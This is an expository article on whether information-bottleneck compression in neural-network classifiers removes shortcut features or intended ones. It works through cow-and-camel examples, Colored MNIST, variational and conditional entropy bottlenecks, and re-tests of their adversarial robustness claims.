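# Does compressing for a task produce robust concepts or shortcuts?

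## What do compression for a task and shortcut learning mean?

The early stages of a neural network that classifies photographs turn the input pixels, X, into a list of numbers called a representation, Z. The last stage computes the label, Y, from Z. Z can hold much less information than X, since most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the label. Which information Z keeps matters a good deal when the network classifies photographs unlike those it was trained on.

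A common example of shortcut learning comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a training set where most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A network trained on these pictures learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

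This was a thought experiment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) credits the real experiment to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but that paper has cows and no camels. In its example, a commercial image tagger gave "cow" 99% confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture but left "cow" out of its top five labels for cows on a beach. The paper's measurements come from wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest. With the region and species held constant, a classifier mislabelled 19% of test images from sites it had seen in training and 41% from new sites. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but slightly increased the ratio between them. So the wider scenery can't fully explain the gap.

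A network that only has to output "cow" or "camel" doesn't need to represent the weather or the make of the camera. If training removes everything useless for the label, what remains may be the concept of a cow, and the network should then still recognize a cow on a beach. But what remains may instead be whatever was easy to learn and predictive in the training photographs, including the grass, and training may have removed details that would have helped later. Deciding between these possibilities first requires a precise definition of "useless for the label".

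### Relevance, measured in bits

The mutual information between two variables, I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If half the photographs show cows and half show camels, the label Y has one bit of uncertainty. I(Z;Y) is then 1 if the representation Z always reveals the label, and 0 if Z is unrelated to it. I(X;Z) measures how much information about the photograph X the representation keeps, whether or not that information is relevant to the label.

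Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, combined the two into one objective. Choose Z so as to minimise

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β is a positive number that fixes the price of relevant information against the price of storage. At β = 0 the best Z is the same for every input. As β grows, more detail gets through. (Other papers attach β to the storage term instead, so a large β can mean the opposite thing there.)

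The older theory of lossy compression needed a distortion measure, a rule for how bad each kind of error is, and choosing that rule meant deciding in advance which features mattered. Tishby and colleagues wanted a second variable, Y, to determine this instead. Their example is a speech recording. If Y is the transcript, the words are relevant and the voice is not; if Y is the speaker's identity, roughly the reverse is true. The objective doesn't take into account what people wanted the label for.

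One identity explains what the objective removes. Since the network computes Z from X alone, the label has no route into Z except through the input, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The first term on the right is the information Z carries about the label. The second is the information Z carries about the input beyond the label, for instance which cow it was and where it stood. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) calls the first "predictive information" and the second "superfluous information". Compression is meant to remove the superfluous information and keep the predictive information. Substituting the identity into the objective gives I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y), which *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) uses directly as a training objective. Each superfluous bit raises this objective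 by 1, while each predictive bit lowers it by β − 1.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines two properties of a representation Z of an input X with label Y. Z is *sufficient* if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it keeps all the information the input carries about the label. It is *minimal* if it has the smallest I(X;Z) of all sufficient representations. The photograph itself is a sufficient representation, so sufficiency alone doesn't require any compression.

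### What is left after full compression

Suppose first that every picture has exactly one correct label, so that Y is a function of X and I(X;Y) equals H(Y), the total uncertainty in the label. A sufficient Z must also determine the label, so by the identity above, I(X;Z) = H(Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The minimum possible value is H(Y), which is achieved by setting Z equal to Y. Any other Z that achieves it has I(X;Z|Y) = 0, meaning that Z contains no information about the picture beyond the label. The minimal sufficient representation is therefore the label, up to a renaming of its values. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a more general uniqueness result, in which minimal representations can use different coordinates but encode the same information about the input.

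The consequence for everything else in the picture takes one more line. Let W be any other property of the photograph, such as the ground, the season or the age of the animal. Because Z determines Y, I(W;Z) = I(W;Y) + I(W;Z|Y), and the last term is zero because Z carries nothing beyond the label. Hence

I(W;Z) = I(W;Y)

A minimal sufficient representation carries exactly as much information about W as the label does. For example, a representation learned to separate cows from camels is no more useful for telling calves from adults than the labels "cow" and "camel" are.

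*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) explains why this makes the bottleneck an awkward way to find interesting structure. In the form with β − 1, the first term is at least zero and I(Z;Y) is at most H(Y). A copy of the label attains both limits, so it is optimal for every β above 1. Below 1, the optimum is a constant, which carries no information. In exact theory, then, varying β does not produce coarser and coarser concepts (dogs, then mammals, then animals).

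They also argue that deterministic labels are the usual case, because even where the true labels are uncertain, most training sets contain each image only once, with one label. The exceptions they list are problems where human labellers disagree and training methods that deliberately make the labels less certain.

Ordinary training has no compression term, and a network can predict well without learning a minimal representation. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a hidden layer of two units so that they could plot it. With a penalty on I(X;Z), the images collapsed into ten compact clusters, one per digit. Without the penalty, the clusters were spread out, and an image's position within its cluster still carried information irrelevant to its class. The derivation describes the result of compressing as far as possible, and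 how far a given network has compressed is an empirical question.

When the label is noisy, the same picture might get either label, and the code should keep the posterior, the list of probabilities of each label given the picture. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) puts two inputs in the same class if and only if their posteriors are equal. It identifies these classes with the minimal sufficient partition of the inputs, which the bottleneck also approaches as β goes to infinity. Inputs with equal posteriors are merged at every β, because in the formal solution that Tishby and colleagues derived, the code for an input depends on the input only through its posterior. In the deterministic case, every probability in the posterior is 0 or 1.

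The table shows an example with equal numbers of cows and camels, where 90% of the cows are on grass and 90% of the camels are on sand. One set of labels always names the animal correctly. The other comes from a hurried labeller who chooses the label by the animal half the time and by the ground the other half. The letters in the table are the codes in the minimal sufficient representation.

| Picture | Share of photographs | Chance of the label "cow", exact labels | Code | Chance of the label "cow", hurried labels | Code |
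|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 1 | A | 1 | P |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 1 | A | 0.5 | Q |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 0 | B | 0.5 | Q |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 0 | B | 0 | R |

With exact labels, there are two codes, and the representation keeps 1 of the 1.47 bits that separate the four kinds of picture. It still carries 0.53 bits about the ground, because the label itself does. With the hurried labels, there are three codes. Code Q groups a cow on sand with a camel on grass, which differ in both animal and ground, because they have the same posterior over the labels. This representation carries 0.9 bits about the animal and 0.9 bits about the ground.

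The hurried case also shows that the word "superfluous" is slightly misleading. The three-code representation has I(X;Z) = 1.37 and I(Z;Y) = 0.9, so 0.47 bits count as superfluous, yet removing any of them would lose predictive information. In general, a representation can exactly meet Fischer's criterion for an ideal representation, I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), only when the label is a deterministic function of the input. Rounding the posterior to a best guess can also lose predictive information. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) notes that a hard predicted label is sufficient only if all the inputs that receive it have the same posterior.

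The codes include information about the ground when it helps to predict the label among pictures of the same animal. Random labelling errors alone don't cause this. If labellers make mistakes at random one time in four, regardless of the ground, the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25 and the table again has two codes.

In the exact-label column, a network that reads only the ground gets 90% of these pictures right, but its representation carries only 0.53 bits about the label, out of a maximum of 1, so it is not sufficient by the definitions above. The network in the cow story has therefore failed to reach the minimal sufficient representation, and this failure is not due to a flaw in the definition. A real training procedure may or may not reach that representation.

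### Shortcuts, intended features and shifts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition of a shortcut that most later work starts from. The paper classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh data from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut feature is a feature that such a rule relies on, while the intended feature is the property of the input that the people who set the task meant the model to use. A distribution shift is a change between the data a model trained on and the data it is later used on, and performance after that change is called out-of-distribution generalization.

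Their toy example is a set of images of stars and moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can tell them apart: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain three-layer network learned position, and it guessed at random when the experimenters moved the shapes. Testing on new images generated the same way as the training set could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify those images correctly. The same paper describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token visible on the X-rays, and combined this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia to make predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

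Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The network can't infer it from the stars and moons, so something outside the data has to specify it.

Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, and the proposed ones classify some features differently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three lines of work, which respectively count a feature as a shortcut if it fails under a shift, if its link to the label is not causal, or if tiny adversarial changes to the input can break it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) instead uses conditional independence, and defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. The grass in the cow photographs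 doesn't meet this definition if the labels are exact, because the ground adds nothing about the label once you know the animal. It is still a shortcut by the test of Geirhos and colleagues, since a rule based on the ground works well until cows appear on other ground. That behavioural test seems to fit people's worries better.

Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, and their results about discarding nuisances hold for that definition. Grass is not a nuisance in this sense, because it shares 0.53 bits of information with the label. In the bottleneck, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to this label in this training distribution. If the label were "pasture or desert", the animal would be the distraction. If the two middle rows of the table were removed, so that no cow stood on sand, animal and ground would be the same variable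 in training. Either one would then be a minimal sufficient representation, and the mathematics would not determine how to classify a cow on a beach.

A property that never varies in training is the extreme case. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fully compressed classifier trained on images from one domain, such as X-rays, retains no information about the features that identify that domain. The paper adds that full compression may not occur in practice.

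### Colored MNIST

Much of the experimental work uses a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built so that an intended feature and a shortcut each match the label at a known rate. They started from the greyscale digits of MNIST and gave each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for 5 to 9. They then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images to get the final label. Last, they coloured the digits red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour in some fraction of the images.

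That fraction depends on the environment, which is a setting in which data are gathered. The link between shortcut and label may differ between environments. The fraction is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment, so colour agrees with the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time, respectively. Digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, which makes it an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

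The dataset deliberately makes colour easier to see than the digit's shape and, in training, a more accurate predictor. The best possible rule based on shape scores 75% in every environment. A rule based only on colour would average 85% across the two training environments and score 10% at test. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, close to the colour rule. The same kind of network scored 73% at test when given only grey digits, so it could learn the shapes.

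"Shift" covers two kinds of change here. When cows move to the beach, the mix of pictures changes, but the correct label for each picture stays the same. In Colored MNIST, the most likely label for a given picture changes. A red 7 has label 1 with a probability of about 94% in the two training environments pooled together, but 25% in the test environment. A representation that is minimal and sufficient for the training distribution therefore captures a relationship between picture and label that no longer holds in the test environment.

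The order of the steps also matters. Colour is assigned after the label flip, so it carries information about the final label that the digit lacks, and a sufficient representation has to keep some of that information. Ahuja and colleagues therefore call the digit "partially informative", and contrast it with tasks like telling cows from camels, where the animal's shape determines the label. They think most datasets with human labels are like this. If so, applying a Colored MNIST result to those datasets requires an argument.

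### The other thing people call compression

So far compression has meant a small I(X;Z), few bits kept about each input. A different literature uses the word for a short description of the model. Two people both have the photographs and one of them also has the labels, which she wants to send to the other in as few bits as possible. She can send a model first and then whatever corrections the labels need given the model's predictions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) states the cost as

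L(θ) − log Q_θ(labels | inputs)

minimised over the parameters θ, where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to write the parameters down and the second term is the number needed for the labels once the receiver has the model. This total is the description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build a theory on it of which features networks pick up as the training data grow.

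The two senses of compression differ even in the cow example. In the table, the animal and the ground each take exactly one bit to represent, so a limit on I(X;Z) doesn't favour the ground. But the ground has a much shorter description, because checking whether the bottom of a picture is green takes only a few parameters, while recognising a cow from any angle takes a great many. A model that simply lists the label of every training photograph has a long description but can have a compressed representation. Its representation can be the bare label, which is as compressed as a sufficient representation can get, while its description is about as long as the list of labels it was supposed to shorten.

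The two ideas are partly connected. Achille and Soatto study a related quantity, the information that a network's weights hold about its training set, and prove bounds that relate it to the information in the representation. Those bounds depend on assumptions about the network and about noise in its weights, and a short description alone does not establish that Z is small.

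## Does discarding irrelevant information make a classifier more robust?

Suppose a network's representation Z keeps 11 bits about each photograph, when the label, cow or camel, takes only one. The other ten describe something else, such as the lighting, the angle or the make of the camera. When those change, Z changes too, and the last stage of the network has to classify values of Z unlike any it was trained on. If Z held only the label bit, a new camera would not change Z.

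Achille and Soatto turned this intuition into a theorem about nuisances, which in their definition affect the input but are independent of the label. If Z is sufficient and N is a nuisance, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the number of bits Z keeps beyond those needed for the label, which is ten in this example. The proof uses the fact that Z depends on the nuisance N and the label Y only through the picture X, so I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;N,Y), the information Z carries about N and Y together. The chain rule splits that into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Since N and Y are independent, knowing N can't reduce the information Z carries about Y, so I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y). For a sufficient Z, I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y).

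The theorem also has a converse. When the picture determines the label, Z always carries exactly the excess information about some nuisance. So a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as it can be if and only if it is minimal. This is attractive because nobody has to list the nuisances. Engineers can design a network to ignore small shifts of the image, but not every shadow, fence and raindrop. Penalizing the information in Z should, in theory, deal with all of them at once.

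Fischer proposed the much broader hypothesis that neural networks fail in several ways because they retain too much information about their training data. They misclassify images after tiny malicious changes, give confident answers about inputs unlike anything in training, and can memorise randomly assigned labels. By Fischer's criterion, a representation retains the ideal amount of information when I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), which Fischer calls the Minimum Necessary Information. With random labels, I(X;Y) is zero, so a network that met the criterion would learn nothing instead of memorising the labels.

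Fischer had no theorem about malicious changes, only an intuition that compression should shrink the influence of fragile features, so an attacker would have to alter them much more to change the label. Testing this experimentally required a version of the bottleneck that could be used to train a network.

### Making the bottleneck trainable

Computing I(X;Z) requires knowing how Z is distributed over all possible inputs, which is out of reach for a large network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with something computable. Their encoder doesn't map an image to a single point. It outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the network draws Z from that distribution at random. A decoder then predicts the label from the noisy Z. Training minimises the average of

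−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second measures how far the distribution for this image, p(z|x), is from a fixed Gaussian r(z) that is the same for all images, called the prior. On average this distance is at least I(X;Z), so pushing it down limits the information that gets through. (Here a larger β means more compression.)

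The encoder incurs no penalty if it outputs the prior for every image, but then its output carries no information about the image. To convey which digit an image shows, it must move the distributions for different digits apart or make them narrower, and either change increases the penalty. Encoding differences that don't help predict the label would increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so images that differ only in those ways end up with overlapping distributions.

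On MNIST, this network got 1.13% of test images wrong, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. About 10 bits per image were enough for good accuracy. That is roughly three times the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten equally common digits, but very little for an image of 784 pixels. Alemi and colleagues also tried ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network scored 80.12% with about 45 bits per image, and 78.87% with over 10,000 bits when they removed the penalty. In that experiment, though, they put the bottleneck on top of a network already trained in the ordinary way, so it could discard features that network had extracted but could not influence which ones were extracted.

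Fischer's alternative, the conditional entropy bottleneck, replaces the single prior with one for each class, each with its own learned centre. A single prior pulls all the classes towards the same place, so it penalizes the information that separates cows from camels as well as the superfluous information. Fischer's version penalizes only the distance from the centre of the correct class. The average penalty is then an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y), the superfluous information alone. In the simplest form, the encoder adds noise of a fixed size, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between its output and the class centre. The labels are needed only during training, so the finished network classifies new images as usual.

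The two objectives are equivalent when mutual information is exact, and differ only in how they approximate it. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, describe the conditional version as the tighter approximation. According to *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, later analysis showed that it is tighter only under certain conditions.

### Early results and a re-test

Most of the experiments used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify them. The attacker typically computes the gradient, the direction of change in the pixels that increases the network's loss fastest, and changes the image in that direction within a fixed limit. The simplest attack does this in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained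 to classify such examples correctly as they are generated during training.

Alemi and colleagues attacked 30 ImageNet photographs, trying to get each one labelled "soccer ball". The attack always worked on the networks without a bottleneck and worked 17 times out of 30 on the network with one. In the other 13 cases, that network still gave a wrong label, but not "soccer ball".

Fischer and Alemi's results were more impressive. They trained 25 networks with different amounts of compression on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Those that trained successfully scored between 93.9% and 95.1% on unaltered images, about the same as an ordinary network (94.4%) and well above an adversarially trained one (87.3%). Under a PGD attack with a limit on the overall size of the change, the best of them scored over 80%, compared with 66% for the ordinary network and 45.7% for the adversarially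 trained one. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the ordinary network's score fell to 8%. Many of the compressed networks still beat the adversarially trained one, although it had been trained to resist this type of attack. Networks with more compression were generally more robust.

The ImageNet experiments used 86 trained networks. For a 50-layer network trained without data augmentation, the conditional bottleneck reduced the error from 24.0% to 22.8% on ordinary images and from 71.3% to 65.4% on images with random noise. For a 152-layer network, accuracy under a targeted PGD attack rose from 0.09% to about 17%.

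If these results had held up, a simple change to the training objective would have provided much of the benefit of adversarial training without reducing accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) retested the results with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*.

The first warning sign was that some bottleneck networks scored well above chance (10%) on MNIST under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by half the range from black to white. Changes of that size can turn any image solid grey, leaving any classifier to guess, so the attack was evidently missing changes that would have worked. Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD repeatedly from different random starting points, with a smaller limit, and accuracy fell to zero as they added restarts.

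On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks beat the adversarially trained network under the standard PGD attack, which suggests the attack was a poor test. Under a combination of stronger attacks, the undefended networks scored zero. The compressed networks' results varied a lot with the random seed, and the best scored 15.8%. Plots of the loss around a test image showed large flat regions with abrupt edges. Where the loss is flat, the gradient gives an attacker little help, even when a damaging change is close by. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that this effect, known as gradient obfuscation, had inflated the earlier results. They did not rule out a real benefit, since 15.8% is more than zero, but they couldn't produce it reliably.

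### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Some papers published after 2021 still rely on the kind of test that failed, so their results are weak evidence of robustness. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025), for example, introduces a new way to estimate the bottleneck objective and reports state-of-the-art adversarial robustness, but measures it with a one-step attack on MNIST.

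*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger attacks. Its networks score about 52% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, one of the attacks Korshunova and colleagues had used. But these networks train on adversarial examples, and the method replaces the compression term with a penalty for differing from the features of a larger, adversarially trained network, so it's hard to credit the 52% to compression. The paper cites a survey in which adversarial training is still the strongest baseline defence.

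Results are more favourable for less common kinds of network. Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, applied a conditional bottleneck to networks that compute with discrete pulses. It improved accuracy under most of the noise they tried and under the attacks they ran, without adversarial training. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) reports that restricting Z to a finite set of codes gave classifiers of radio signals large gains against attackers with full access to the model.

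Other work casts doubt on Fischer's intuition that compression would suppress fragile features. Many of these features are patterns too faint for people to see that still help classify new images correctly. Because they carry information about the label, a penalty on superfluous information would not necessarily remove them.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied defences meant to stop attackers reconstructing the photographs used to train face-recognition networks. Three of the defences aim to make the network depend less on information in its training images, one by directly penalising the mutual information between the images and the representation. All three made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the more privacy a defence provided, the more vulnerable the network became. Torp and colleagues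 attribute this to a shift towards fragile features. However, using a different measure of dependence, they found that the defences mostly hadn't reduced it. The result is therefore a reason to distrust penalties that are supposed to compress, but weaker evidence about what real compression would do.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) report in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the standard quantity I(X;Z) fails to track a network's vulnerability to attack, whereas an alternative based on how input features work in combination does. They estimate information by sorting neuron outputs into bins, which they acknowledge can be quite inaccurate. The claim that compression alone protects against adversarial attacks looks much weaker than it did in 2020. The 2021 criticism doesn't apply to the improvements on ordinary and noisy images, because those don't depend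 on an attacker's gradients.

### What the generalization bounds guarantee

A separate argument for compression comes from learning theory, which studies the generalization gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new samples and on its training set. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) proves that if the features are fixed in advance, features with fewer bits need fewer training examples to keep this gap small, but that this guarantee disappears when the network learns the features from the same examples. For example, an encoder that memorises the binary label of every training photograph can have a representation of at most one bit and still be useless on new pictures.

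Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, dealt with this by adding a second quantity. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, they proved that with high probability the gap is at most on the order of

√( ( I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) ) / n )

where n is the number of training examples, φ is the encoder and S is the training set. The first quantity is the superfluous information in the representation. The second is the information the encoder holds about its training set, which is very large for the encoder that memorises. Both have to be small for the bound to be useful. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way".

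Researchers dispute how much the bound explains in practice. In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) argue that bounds based on mutual information, including this one, become vacuous in most reasonable setups, meaning they allow any error. They add that experiments have found no consistent relation between mutual information and the gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues found a correlation in many of their own experiments. Sefidgaran and colleagues prefer a bound based on the description length of the representations.

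Who is right makes no difference for shortcuts, because all these bounds concern new samples from the same distribution as the training set. In the cow example with exact labels, a network that represents only the ground keeps 0.47 superfluous bits, and one that represents only the animal keeps none. With a million training photographs, 0.47 bits add less than a thousandth to the square root. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect the first network to score about 90% on new photographs from the same source, and it will. But it will score zero on photographs where all the cows are on sand and all the camels are on grass.

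### Shortcuts are not nuisances

The theorem about nuisances doesn't limit how much Z can keep about the grass either, because the grass is related to the label. Achille and Soatto mention avoiding "spurious correlations" between nuisances and labels as a benefit of invariance. But their nuisances are independent of the label, so these correlations can only be coincidences in a finite training set. For instance, all the cows in a set of twenty photographs might happen to face left. More data would remove that coincidence, but cows would still mostly stand on grass.

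Tests with random corruption have the same limitation. Noise and blur affect cows and camels alike, so they are nuisances in the strict sense, and a network can cope with them while relying entirely on the ground. It might even cope better than a network that looks for the outline of an animal, because a blurred field is still green. A network like this could also do well against adversarial attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Korshunova and colleagues, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is not enough to turn a pasture into a beach. (Insensitivity can also go too far, when a network ignores changes that do alter the correct label.)

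*Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that favours simpler, lower-entropy representations. The classifier did better on corrupted images and on a dataset of house numbers, which the paper takes as evidence that the penalty makes it less susceptible to "superficial shortcuts". That inference is doubtful because neither test includes a feature that predicted the label in training and then stopped predicting it, so a network that relies on shortcuts could have made the same gains.

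Fischer and Alemi's closest experiment to such a test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that exploit common weaknesses of image classifiers, such as relying on a texture that often accompanies a class. The bottleneck improved accuracy on these photographs by only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, depending on the network, and every network still got more than 83% of them wrong. The photographs are hard to classify for several reasons, so even this small gain may not come from using fewer shortcuts.

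Korshunova and colleagues also built a small problem in which the two features are known exactly. The sign of the first feature always gives the label, and its values range from −10 to 10. The sign of the second matches the label 90% of the time, and its values stay between −1 and 1. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which is one bit. The variational bottleneck they trained used both features, so an attacker could cause errors just by shifting the second by 1. They suggest several possible causes, including the approximations in the objective and the training algorithm, but do not identify which was responsible. The ideal solution to this problem is robust, but in Colored MNIST even an ideal sufficient representation keeps some of the colour. A bottleneck there needs an additional constraint, such as the requirement of invariance across environments that Ahuja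 and colleagues combine with it.

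## When does a bottleneck keep the intended feature, and when the shortcut?

Compression can remove either a shortcut or the intended feature. Which one it removes depends on how much information each carries about the label in the training data, and on whether the shortcut carries information about the label that the intended feature lacks.

### The intended feature determines the label

Ahuja and colleagues reduce the cow problem to two binary inputs, the animal and the ground. The animal is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, with equal probability, and the label always equals the animal. The ground is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. It equals the animal with probability p, which is above one half and varies between environments.

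A representation can keep the animal, the ground or both. Each of these is a fixed function of the picture, so I(X;Z) is simply the entropy H(Z), the uncertainty in Z measured in bits. For p = 0.9 the figures are:

| Representation | Entropy | Lowest possible training error |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and ground | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Animal only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Ground only | 1 bit | 10% |

Requiring zero training error rules out keeping only the ground, and preferring low entropy rules out keeping both the animal and the ground, so the bottleneck keeps only the animal. The same happens for any p between 1/2 and 1, because adding the ground to the animal always increases entropy and never adds information about the label.

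In this case, compression helps only with unfamiliar backgrounds, because a classifier with zero training error already handles familiar backgrounds in new proportions. Suppose a linear classifier gives the animal a weight of 1 and the ground a weight of 0.5, and answers "cow" when the total reaches 0.75. It makes no errors in training, since a cow on sand scores 1 and a camel on grass scores 0.5, and it would still make none if every cow moved to sand. It fails only when the ground takes a value that never occurred in training. If some very pale ground had the value −5, a cow on it would score −1.5 and the classifier would answer "camel". A classifier that ignores the ground can't make this mistake.

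Ahuja and colleagues also show that compression speeds up learning in this example. Ordinary gradient descent eventually ignores the ground, but very slowly. In their calculation for p = 0.9, a bottleneck penalty brings the ground's weight below 0.1% of the animal's at a time when the ratio without the penalty is still at least 9%. But Korshunova and colleagues trained a variational bottleneck on a small problem with almost the same structure, and it still used both features.

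### The shortcut adds information about the label

In the training environments of Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees with it 85% of the time on average. Treat shape as a single bit, recording whether the digit is 5 or more, and treat the two labels as equally common. A bit that agrees with the label with probability a then carries 1 − h(a) bits about it, where

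h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

This gives 0.19 bits for shape and 0.39 for colour. Their errors are independent given the label, so the two together give more information than either alone. They point to the same label in 67.5% of images, and that label is correct 94% of the time. When they conflict, in the other 32.5%, colour is right 65% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.675 × h(0.94) + 0.325 × h(0.65), or about 0.51 bits, so shape and colour together give 0.49 bits.

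A sufficient representation must therefore keep both shape and colour. Their four combinations have different probabilities of label 1 (94%, 65%, 35% and 6%), so merging any of them loses information. The table shows the effect of sorting the images into fewer groups. The accuracies are for the best classifier that can be fitted to the pooled training data.

| What the representation distinguishes | Bits kept about the image | Bits about the label | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
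|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour (four groups) | 1.91 | 0.49 | 85% | 10% |
| Red 5–9, green 0–4, and all the rest (three groups) | 1.58 | 0.47 | 80% | 42.5% |
| Colour only | 1 | 0.39 | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.19 | 75% | 75% |

If the representation can take only two values, colour is the best choice for predicting the training labels, but it scores 10% at test. Adding shape to colour takes another 0.91 bits of storage and adds only 0.10 bits of information about the label, so a tight bottleneck drops shape first. Among representations that sort images into groups like these, colour alone minimises the bottleneck objective for every β between about 2.6 and 7.7.

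Relaxing the bottleneck completely doesn't help at test either. With all four groups available, the best classifier for the training data still follows colour whenever the two conflict, so it makes exactly the same decisions as a classifier that sees only colour. The difference is that the four-group representation still contains the shape, and somebody with new labelled images could retrain the last stage to use it. With the colour-only representation, they would have to start again from the pictures. (The three-group representation does better at test only because the classifier has to guess when shape and colour conflict, and they conflict in 70% of test images.)

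A plain bottleneck keeps colour rather than digit shape because colour predicts the label better. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) gives a different reason for expecting this, that colour has lower entropy than shape. That is true of the full shape, with all its variations in handwriting, but an encoder needs only one bit to represent whether the digit is 5 or more, the same as for colour.

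An example from Ahuja and colleagues needs the same qualification. Their label depends on whether two intended bits differ, with some noise, and the shortcut is a less noisy copy of the label. They argue that the bottleneck would reject the two intended bits because together they have more entropy than the shortcut. But an encoder could keep a single bit recording whether the two differ. The bottleneck would still favor the shortcut, because it carries more information about the label than that single bit does.

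A real dataset belongs here or with the cow example depending on where its labels came from. Datasets labelled by people usually belong with the cow example, but Ahuja and colleagues mention blurred photographs as an exception, because labellers may rely on the background in those. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. Nobody produced that label by looking at the image, so the relationship between image and label may differ elsewhere.

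### The two features agree perfectly in training

If no cow in the training set stands on sand and no camel on grass, the animal and the ground are both minimal sufficient representations, so they score the same on the bottleneck objective at every β. Which one the network learns must then depend on something outside the information theory, such as which encoders the network can implement or how easily training finds each feature.

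Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, constructed an example where the restriction on the encoder determines which feature the bottleneck keeps. The intended feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and its sign gives the label. The shortcut is −1 or 1 in the first training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the second. Its sign also gives the label during training, but is reversed at test time.

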